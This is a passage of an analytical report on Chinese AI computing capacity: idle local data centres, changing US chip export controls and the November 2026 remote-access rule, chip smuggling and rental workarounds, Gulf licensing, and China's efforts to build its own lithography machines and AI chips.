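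The most quoted figure is that up to 80 per cent of the new capacity was idle. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) shows that the magazine's reporter, Caiwei Chen, took it from Chinese technology and business news outlets, which the magazine named as Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr. The figure is a press estimate that later articles repeated, and "up to" makes it a maximum, so it is weak evidence about the average centre.

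Other sources also suggest low use but do not confirm the number. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, an Australian commentary, puts use at some western Chinese centres as low as 20 to 30 per cent. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*, published in November 2025 by the state research institute CAICT, reported that use varied widely between AI data centres, and that those built by local governments and state-owned companies had the most room to improve. It gave no national average.

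The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cited a lower figure from a government report, which found that companies' privately held servers used less than 5 per cent of their processing capacity. That figure is for central processing units, the general-purpose chips in any server, so it is weak evidence of how much AI chips are used.

"Use" can also refer to how many chips are rented, how much of the time they run, or how much of their theoretical performance they deliver. A centre may have rented out all its chips to customers who leave them idle at night, and even a chip that runs around the clock spends part of its time waiting for data. CAICT found that a Chinese cluster counts as good if it gets 40 to 50 per cent of its theoretical performance during training, so a fully rented centre could still deliver less than half of its advertised compute.

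### Why did so many centres stand idle?

Local officials had reasons to build data centres whether or not anyone needed them. According to The Strategist, they wanted investment, growth and political credit, and offered developers subsidies, tax breaks and cheap rent. Shaanxi was not one of the regions Beijing had chosen for its national data-centre programme, but it built 22 large centres anyway, hoping to be chosen later. Xi Jinping eventually complained about provinces crowding into AI and computing power, asking, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?"

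Cheap electricity drew many projects to poorly suited places. The national programme, launched in 2022, encouraged companies to move computing to the west, where solar power could cost 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 in parts of the east. Some of these sites lacked fast data links, skilled workers and local customers. Distance matters little for training, but it matters for inference, when a user is waiting for an answer, and demand was shifting towards inference just as the centres opened.

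Many centres were also too small or had the wrong chips. CAICT says that training a large model from scratch takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips, and that a typical small local centre is suited only to adapting or running existing models. It puts such a centre's capacity at around 100 petaflops (10^17 operations a second), which is the theoretical performance of about a hundred H100s. The centres had chips from several manufacturers, and a program written for one kind often needs substantial changes to run on another.

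It may be possible to join small centres into one large cluster, but it is harder than their combined chip count suggests. CAICT reports that China Unicom, a state telecoms company, trained a model across sites 300 kilometres apart and kept more than 95 per cent of the performance of a single cluster. That demonstration used a well-prepared link, so it does not show that dozens of mismatched local centres could do the same.

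Finally, many owners did not know how to run what they had bought. Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) summarised Chinese reports that builders lacked the skill for complex AI work and had overestimated demand. CAICT, which has good reason to avoid criticising state projects, also describes a habit of focusing on construction and neglecting operation.

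Libya's centrifuge workshop also sat unused, but China had plenty of people who could have used the chips, mostly working for other organisations. ByteDance was running one of the most reliable large clusters anywhere while local governments were looking for tenants. Some local centres did well. CAICT says that one in the eastern port city of Ningbo has run at over 80 per cent since opening in 2023, although CAICT was choosing success stories. The idle centres are good evidence that an owner needs customers and competent operators as well as hardware, but not that China as a whole lacked customers or operators.

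### Shortage and spare capacity in 2026

By April 2026 Chinese AI companies were complaining of the opposite problem, a shortage of chips. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported that major developers and cloud companies were limiting access and raising prices because demand, especially for coding assistants, had outrun the supply of chips. Alibaba's cloud business raised the price of renting AI chips by 5 to 34 per cent that month, according to TrendForce, a market research company, and Tencent's cloud business announced a 5 per cent rise from May.

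Rising demand must have filled some of the idle centres. But others may still be idle despite the shortage, because a company that needs thousands of fast, identical chips near its users gains little from a hundred slow ones in Gansu. China was also adding capacity very quickly. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) puts the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, up 177 per cent in a year. On paper, that equals about 2.2 million H100s. The target in an official plan is 9,800 exaflops by the end of 2030, which would need growth of only about 40 per cent a year.

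The Chinese state has tried to prevent wasteful building as well as find users for existing data centres. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated an industry ministry document on a campaign whose aims included reducing overcapacity. According to The Strategist, Beijing wants every data centre to reach at least 60 per cent utilisation, and has barred large new ones in cities where existing centres are below 50 per cent. Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* describes the target as getting 60 per cent of the country's centres online, which is a different measure because a centre can be online but barely used.

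The more ambitious remedy is a national computing network, which would let a customer in Shanghai use spare chips in another province. Officials have compared it to a public utility, and *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (Zhang, 2026) describes it as a project lasting decades. *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (China Daily, 2026) reports that a national platform is gradually connecting 31 provincial-level regions and that its marketplace has more than 10,000 business users. Neither figure measures how heavily the chips are used.

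Some of the policy may repeat the earlier mistake. Ma (2026) argues in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* that the latest energy plan treats computing as a way to use up surplus wind and solar power, which favours more building in the west. Inner Mongolia at least has a good connection to Beijing, with a delay of at most 5 milliseconds, and 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies have moved there. More remote regions such as Qinghai and Xinjiang also have surplus power, but companies there may have the same trouble finding staff and customers.

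Ma also cites an estimate that the largest American cloud companies spend about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as the four largest Chinese ones. He suggests that Chinese companies spend less partly because they rely on state-backed data centres. If so, they have handed local governments much the same work that Anthropic and OpenAI have handed to companies such as Amazon and Oracle. Those companies lose money on an empty data centre, while local officials gain from opening one whether or not anyone uses it.

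## How much power do export controls give over a chip buyer?

Chinese AI companies were short of chips in 2026 partly because the United States decides which chips Nvidia and its competitors may sell them. China is the hardest test of that power because its companies have had four years, plenty of money and a strong motive to get around the controls. The controls have kept these companies from buying as many good chips as they wanted, but have done much less to restrict who uses a chip after delivery. The United States has also weakened its position by changing the terms so often.

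### Eight changes in four years

The first broad controls came in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) summarises them as covering advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, and some chip-making equipment. Nvidia could no longer sell its A100 or H100 to China without a licence. But the limits depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed that exchange and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

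In October 2023 BIS adopted total processing performance (TPP), a measure that was harder to design around. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,400.

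| Date | What the United States did | What it meant for Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences for the best AI chips | They bought the A800 and H800 instead |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits and extended them to Chinese-owned companies abroad | They bought the H20 instead |
| January 2025 | Announced licences for chip sales worldwide | Little, because BIS never enforced the rule |
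| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20 | Sales stopped |
| July 2025 | Promised licences for the H20 | Sales could resume |
| January 2026 | Offered case-by-case licences for the H200 | A much better chip became available in principle |
| May 2026 | Confirmed that Chinese-owned companies abroad still need licences | Installed chips could keep running |
| November 2026 | Restricted chips for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Renting compute abroad became harder |

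The export rules changed every seven months on average. A developer has to plan its compute about two years ahead, so a Chinese company could expect the rules to change several times between deciding on a cluster and switching it on.

Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with export controls, and sold $4.6 billion worth in the quarter that ended in April 2025. That month the government told Nvidia that the chip now needed a licence. Nvidia could not deliver another $2.5 billion of orders, and took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and components it no longer needed. In July, after a meeting between President Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, the government said it would grant licences. Trump announced in August that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue in return.

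Under the January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS was willing to consider licences for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, including the H200. The H200's TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20, whose sales BIS had stopped nine months earlier.

The conditions were strict, however. A seller had to certify that exports to China would not delay American customers' orders or use foundry capacity they needed. Its total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from every shipment. Buyers had to screen the people using their chips remotely, and each application had to list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

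Testing the chips in the United States also brought them through American customs, where the government could charge a 25 per cent tariff. Trump had already said he wanted a quarter of the proceeds. Export licences had become a source of income as well as a security measure, which gave the government a reason to keep granting them.

The Federal Register text kept the old presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for Shanghai than for Singapore. This looks odd, even though the likely reasoning is that an American licence for Shanghai comes with conditions and a customs record.

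### How a Chinese company could rent what it could not buy

Chinese companies could also get compute by renting chips abroad and using them over the internet. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia, then sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies. American rules had mostly controlled where a chip went and who owned it, so they usually didn't cover a Chinese customer who only rented a chip abroad.

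The worldwide rule of January 2025 would have restricted this trade indirectly. It would have let companies from the United States and 18 allies and partners buy fairly freely, while capping sales to most other countries. According to *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, each capped country could have received chips with a combined TPP of 790 million from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that gave security assurances could have received up to double that. Southeast Asian data centres would have had to share their countries' allowances among all their customers.

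In May 2025 the new administration said that it would not enforce the 2025 rule and would replace it, which took eighteen months. In the meantime, exporters were unsure whether they still needed licences to sell to Chinese-owned companies abroad. That requirement dated from November 2023, but the 2025 rule had moved it into the section that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was no longer enforcing. At the end of May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied.

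The guidance did not cover Chinese customers renting from a non-Chinese company. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says the long delay in replacing the 2025 rule let billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips flow to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

Officials also suspected Megaspeed of sending the chips themselves to China, which would be more serious than renting them out. They opened an investigation in 2024, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), a trade-press report. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list. American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive that month. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) relays a New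 York Times report that the Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation in November 2026. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws.

### The November 2026 rule

The replacement finally came in mid-November 2026 and took effect on the 19th. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out two main restrictions, one based on where the chips are going and the other on who will use them. (Under a presidential order, it calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout.)

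Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. No licence is needed if the chips are for a company whose ultimate parent has its head office in the United States, provided the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft or Amazon could therefore install chips in Malaysia without the licence required for a Malaysian operator.

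The restriction on users applies to data centres in any foreign country and covers customers with head offices or ultimate parents in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide such customers with a "significant" amount of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's note, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s with a TPP of 15,800 each.

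The threshold is low enough to rule out frontier training at a single site. The 90-day run on 100,000 H100s in the earlier example would take about 32 years on 760. But a small customer could still use 760 chips to adapt an existing model or run one for many users. The rule counts data centres that share work over a network as one, to stop a large customer from renting 700 chips in each of twenty places.

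Ordinary export rules mostly apply when goods move, but this rule can apply to a chip that stays where it is. If a data centre bought its chips for German customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, the change of use can require a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even if the present owner was not involved in the original sale. Companies also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign goods with only a little American content.

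Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt. This could be a large exception, since ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese customers run online shops and social media platforms that use such systems. A data centre operator cannot always tell whether a customer is using chips to recommend videos or to train a language model.

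The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers outside the United States to have advanced chips made at foundries such as TSMC. It formally repeals the unenforced worldwide rule of 2025, including the national caps. The United States has replaced a plan to ration chips to most of the world with close control of five countries and one group of customers. Older licence requirements for China, the Gulf states and some others remain.

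### Malaysia's first two weeks under the rule

Malaysia has more to lose than most countries. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts data-centre investment there at nearly $100 billion since 2021. On 18 November, the day before the US rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister told operators to comply with it.

Five days later the United States put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba. Under the order, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), sellers need a licence to supply these companies with anything covered by American export rules, and BIS will normally refuse it. The order cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place, so the government could act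 without the proof it would need in a criminal trial.

Malaysia responded within a day. Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, reports that the investment authority would advise every data centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. American law does not require a Malaysian landlord to evict a blacklisted tenant. The Malaysian government extended the effect of the blacklist because it did not want its whole industry to fall under suspicion. (It also pointed out that one of the three companies listed under Malaysia is Indonesian and does not operate there.)

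The wider effect is still uncertain. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one anonymous person's guess, made within days of the rule, but it gives some idea of how much operators had counted on Chinese customers.

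The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that on 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere. Malaysia can keep welcoming Chinese investors, but it cannot supply them with Nvidia chips. His objection will matter most if those investors can bring their own chips.

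### New chips, spare parts and installed chips

A government that controls exports can refuse to let a buyer have new chips, refuse parts and service for the chips the buyer already has, or restrict how the buyer uses them. The United States has relied overwhelmingly on refusing new chips. This takes effect gradually. For example, a buyer cut off in 2026 might still have 9 to 16 per cent of the leader's compute two years later.

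Refusing to supply spare parts would speed up the decline. If 2 to 5 per cent of a cluster's servers failed each month, the range IBM reported for hardware failures, and the owner could not repair any of them, 54 to 78 per cent would be left after a year. This is a worst case, because an owner can take parts from failed servers or buy cables and power supplies elsewhere. Chinese repair shops also fix banned chips. Reuters found about a dozen such businesses in 2025, and one said it could repair up to 500 Nvidia chips a month.

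The United States has used this power fully against chip factories. The October 2022 rules barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese factories without a licence, and American equipment makers called their engineers home. It has used the power much less against data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its May 2026 guidance that genuine data centre operators did not have to stop using or servicing their chips, "until further notice". The Megaspeed listing departs from this by covering spare parts as well as new chips, but it applies to only seven companies.

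The November rule is the first serious large-scale attempt to restrict the use of installed chips. Its main weakness is that BIS cannot switch a chip off. Nvidia says its products contain no kill switch, and an inspector in Washington cannot see which company is using a server in Johor. A data centre that ignores the February deadline mainly risks losing access to new chips. That risk is serious for an operator that plans to expand, but less serious for one that already has all the chips it wants and a Chinese customer willing to rent them for years.

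The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore also threatens the host country. It says that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia's quick response suggests that such threats work on a country with many other American investors.

Buyers of nuclear fuel accepted similar continuing controls decades ago. Many, for example, need American consent to reprocess their used fuel. But they agreed to those terms in advance, in treaties, whereas the November rule imposes new terms on chips that companies had already bought. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental deals contestable.

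### What the United Arab Emirates received

The United Arab Emirates has plenty of money and electricity but needs American permission for every large order of chips. Its main AI company, G42, once worked closely with Chinese suppliers, including Huawei. In December 2023, G42's chief executive said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under a security agreement worked out with the American and Emirati governments.

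The first chips went to Microsoft's own data centres in the country. Microsoft has said that it had brought in the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips by the end of the Biden administration, and that in September 2025 it received licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), the total is equivalent to about 26,000 H100s. The licences were easier to grant because an American company controlled all the chips.

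Trump offered much more when he visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The two governments announced an AI campus with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, and Reuters reported a preliminary agreement for up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In return, the UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones and to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

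The licences came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements, and allowed Humain, a Saudi company, to buy the same amount. G42's allowance was about a third of what it might have expected for a single year. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the planned campus could power 2.5 million of them, and the licensed chips would use 1.4 per cent of its capacity.

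The United States gets most of its influence over the UAE by licensing chips in small batches. A buyer waiting for its next batch has a strong reason to keep its promises, which it would mostly lose if it received all 2.5 million chips at once. The UAE still did better than it would have under the 2025 rule, since G42's allocation alone represents more computing power than the 50,000 H100s the whole country could have received under that rule's basic cap.

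The arrangement also ties the United States to the UAE. American companies have planned large sites there, and a president who stopped the chip exports would strand their investments as well as G42's. Morrison Foerster confirms that the November 2026 rule restores the older licence requirement for several groups of countries, including both Gulf states.

### How many chips reach China illegally?

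Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips there in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. This range is too wide to show much more than that smuggling was substantial. The middle estimate exceeds the 100,000 chips in the earlier example's cluster.

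Prosecutions confirm that the smuggling trade exists but reveal only part of it. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, or 4 per cent of the middle estimate for 2024. Workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. On the day of the announcement, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, one of the models prosecutors had seized.

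Smuggled chips are also less useful than the same number bought openly. They arrive in small batches spread across many buyers, often at higher prices and without a warranty, while frontier training needs thousands of identical chips in one place. Smuggling therefore suits universities and small companies better than a developer that wants to match the leaders, although a well-funded buyer could collect several batches.

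Renting solved most of these problems because the chips' owner bought them legally, kept them together and repaired them. Renting was probably the more important gap in the controls for large Chinese developers. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that the November rule would affect China much more than blacklisting any single company, AsiaOne reports.

### The seller's influence in Washington

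China, including Hong Kong, brought Nvidia $17 billion in its 2025 financial year, about 13 per cent of its revenue, so the company had good reason to oppose the controls. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, argued that selling to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while refusing to sell would give the market to Chinese chipmakers. Koren described Huang and Nvidia as "key drivers" of that argument in Washington. The reversals over the H20 and the H200 both followed Huang's approach.

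His influence ended abruptly when he resigned in November 2026, after press reports of an affair with a woman who had worked at Megaspeed. Days later the government published the rule that Commerce had failed to produce for eighteen months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed and that Commerce had not.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. According to TechSpot, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that Commerce had resisted to the end.

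This doesn't prove that Nvidia dictated policy, since Trump also wanted a trade deal with China and some officials sincerely agreed with Huang. But for years a buyer's access to chips depended on an argument inside the American government, in which the largest seller took the buyer's side and the result could change within a week.

### What China can refuse

China has limited purchases too. In July 2025, just after the United States agreed to allow H20 sales to China again, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had hidden security flaws. Officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October, roughly 1 per cent of what it had sold in the quarter before the licence requirement stopped sales. The company blamed the low sales on geopolitics and growing competition in China.

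Something similar happened with the H200. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs officers had orders not to let it in, and two weeks later that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large companies. Beijing seems to have wanted its best developers to have enough foreign chips to keep working, but not so many that they would stop buying Chinese ones. A government that turns down chips its own companies want is harder to threaten with the loss of them, though those companies end up with less compute.

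China's strongest countermeasure has been to restrict mineral exports. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the powerful magnets inside cars, weapons and chip-making machines. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and some carmakers soon had to stop production. When the United States decided to allow H20 sales to China again that July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the decision was part of a deal over magnets.

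In October 2025 China announced controls modelled on the American ones. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. A $100 million machine would require a licence if it contained $100,000 of Chinese rare earths, compared with $25 million of controlled American parts under the ordinary American threshold. China also planned to review any exports meant for making advanced chips case by case.

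Trump and President Xi Jinping met weeks later, at the end of October, and China suspended the new mineral rules for a year. The United States also suspended for a year a rule that had extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted company. China had therefore used minerals to get an American export control suspended only a month after BIS introduced it.

Rare earths, like uranium, are fairly common in the ground but hard to process. Other countries can build refineries in a few years if they accept the cost and pollution, which is probably quicker than reproducing TSMC and ASML, so China's leverage may fade sooner than America's. In a short dispute, though, the mineral controls do damage faster, because buyers run out of magnets in weeks, while the chips they already have last for years.

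### Two finished models

The same powers can reach an American developer that has already obtained its compute and trained its models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not offer them to customers again until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

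The 2025 rule would have required licences to export the files of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS never enforced that part either, and removed it in November. The June order came while the requirement was not being enforced, so Commerce evidently did not need that requirement to stop a finished model.

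## Can a buyer that is cut off make its own chips?

A supplier's power over a chip buyer lasts until the buyer can make good enough chips itself. China is the only restricted buyer that has tried this on a large scale. By late 2026 Huawei was selling its own AI chips across China but could not get enough of them made, and the factories that made them still relied on foreign machines. China also had a prototype EUV machine, but it was probably years away from making chips for sale.

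### The prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in early 2025. That December, the machine was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

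The account relies on anonymous sources, but the project almost certainly exists. Asia Times notes that a scornful commentary in the Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, did not deny that the laboratory existed. In October 2026 Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

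Former ASML engineers built the machine by reverse-engineering ASML's designs. Many were Chinese-born and recently retired, so they had the knowledge but fewer ties to the company. Since 2019 China has offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses that start at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit received his bonus and an identity card in a false name, then found former colleagues inside who were also using aliases. Reuters' sources thought that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without these people, as one would expect if much of ASML's skill is tacit.

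The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. About 100 recent graduates take apart lithography components and reassemble them while a camera films each desk. They get a bonus if they succeed.

The optics have caused the most trouble, because the team could not obtain mirrors like those Zeiss makes for ASML. The light source is also weak. Asia Times describes two Chinese teams working on light sources, one under Lin Nan, a former ASML scientist, and the other at the Harbin Institute of Technology. Chinese media put the Harbin source at around 100 watts, compared with nearly 600 for ASML's. In October 2026 a third group, the start-up Langdao Silex, showed a source of just over 15 watts with 90 per cent Chinese components. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that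 the company needs another three to five years to bring it to market.

Each part of a wafer needs a fixed dose of light, so with equally good optics, halving the light source's power doubles the exposure time. A wafer layer that takes 15 seconds to expose at 600 watts would take 90 seconds at 100 watts and ten minutes at 15 watts. A slow machine could still make a few chips for an army or a demonstration, but hardly enough to fill data centres.

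South Korean specialists are much more doubtful than Reuters' sources. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, suspects the announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless. He says China claimed to have an older kind of lithography machine a few years ago, but he has not heard of anyone using it in mass production. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says state-backed projects have to show results and can attract new money by publicising prototypes.

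ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with its machines went on sale in 2019. China would have to make the same progress in five years instead of eighteen to meet even the later target. Its one large advantage is that commercial EUV already exists, so "they aren't starting from zero", as Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at SemiAnalysis, told Reuters. A working chip of some kind by 2030 therefore seems possible. Reliable high-volume production is much harder, and the Korean timetable looks more plausible for that.

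### How good is the Manhattan Project comparison?

Reuters' sources called the effort China's Manhattan Project, and the comparison fits its secrecy and political priority. State media have identified Ding Xuexiang, a confidant of Xi Jinping, as the head of the country's semiconductor strategy. Huawei coordinates companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers between them, a role somewhat like that of DuPont and Union Carbide, which supplied industrial organisation to the US Army. According to Chinese media reports cited by Asia Times, Huawei and SiCarrier, a state-backed equipment maker in Shenzhen, coordinate more than 3,000 researchers working on several kinds of chipmaking tool.

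That is a tiny fraction of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce of 125,310, though most of those people built or operated plants, which a lithography laboratory does not need to do.

The two projects also have different goals. General Groves needed enough material for a few bombs, at almost any price. A chip industry needs dozens of lithography machines that run continuously for years, and ASML will keep improving its own machines in the meantime. The Manhattan Project finished in less than four years, while China's drive for semiconductor self-sufficiency took six to reach a prototype.

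Pakistan's centrifuge programme is a closer match in some ways, because it too relied on what an insider, A. Q. Khan, had learned in Europe. Montgomery suspects that copying Khan's design slowed Pakistan down, and China runs the same risk if it insists on reproducing a machine whose mirrors only Zeiss can supply.

But the Chinese light-source teams use solid-state lasers instead of ASML's carbon dioxide lasers, partly because Chinese industry is already good at making solid-state lasers and partly to avoid patents. In an experiment, Lin's team turned 3.42 per cent of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, compared with a commercial standard of 5.5 per cent. Montgomery would advise choosing a design that suits local industry, although the former ASML engineers know less about how to make this one work.

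### What SMIC can print without EUV

ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. Huawei's main manufacturer, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older kind, and prints the finest layers in several passes.

This works better than many people expected. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) reports that the company took apart a Huawei phone and found a Kirin 9030 processor made with N+3, SMIC's newest process. But it concludes that N+3 will not be viable for making data-centre AI chips. These are much larger than phone chips, and TechInsights expects low yields because of the limits of DUV and because the process is new.

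Under the yield formula, e^(−A × D), the share of chips that work falls exponentially as their area, A, grows. SMIC does not publish its defect rate, D, so the table assumes 0.5 defects per square centimetre, which would be poor but not hopeless. It also assumes that a wafer has room for 640 square centimetres of chips, ignoring the extra space that large chips waste at the edge, and that the factory tests the pieces before joining them.

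| Design | Yield of each piece | Complete processors per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chip, 1 cm² | 61% | 388 |
| AI chip in one 8 cm² piece | 1.8% | 1 |
| AI chip in two 4 cm² pieces | 14% | 11 |
| AI chip in four 2 cm² pieces | 37% | 29 |

The table supports TechInsights's claim about a large chip made in one piece, but a designer can recover much of the lost yield by splitting the chip into smaller pieces. Huawei's 910C already joins two pieces of silicon in one package, and spare circuits would improve the yield further. Splitting a chip requires more packaging work and slows communication between the pieces.

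TechInsights is also judging commercial success, and it says China might develop the process anyway out of national pride. A state that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips might rationally pay several times the normal cost to make its own. The number it could make would then depend on how many wafers SMIC can spare.

Huawei's plans suggest that it expects to be able to make its own AI chips. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that in September the company moved up the training version of a future chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, while admitting that supply could not keep up with demand. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). But Nvidia is easy to outsell there because the US and Chinese governments have together kept out most of its best chips. Huawei's sales also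 don't settle the argument about N+3, because SMIC can make AI chips with its older process too.

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. If each has a half to a third of the performance of Nvidia's H200, as Patel said, the year's output would equal 200,000 to 300,000 H200s, enough for two or three clusters of the size used in the earlier examples. By comparison, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in a single quarter. TechInsights took apart 910C chips in 2025 and found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so at least part of the early output came from foreign stock that Huawei cannot easily replace.

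### A Chinese machine with German lenses

SMIC also needs to replace its DUV machines eventually, and here China has made more progress. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reports that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines by July 2026, for limited commercial use. (These put a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print smaller features.)

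Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, describes a Financial Times investigation into the leading Chinese lithography machine. Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company that came out of SiCarrier, helped to develop it, and both SMIC and Huawei are testing it on their production lines. Its projection lenses come from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. It is unclear how the lenses reached Shanghai. Yuliangsheng could build a few machines with lenses obtained indirectly, but it can hardly plan regular production if it cannot order them.

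Huawei invests in the suppliers and helps them get their machines into factories. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that the work needs thousands of vendors and customers to coordinate, with "a central orchestrating power". ASML and its customers achieved similar coordination through contracts and decades of shared plans. China is trying to do it much faster by putting one large customer in charge.

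### Why memory may hold Huawei back

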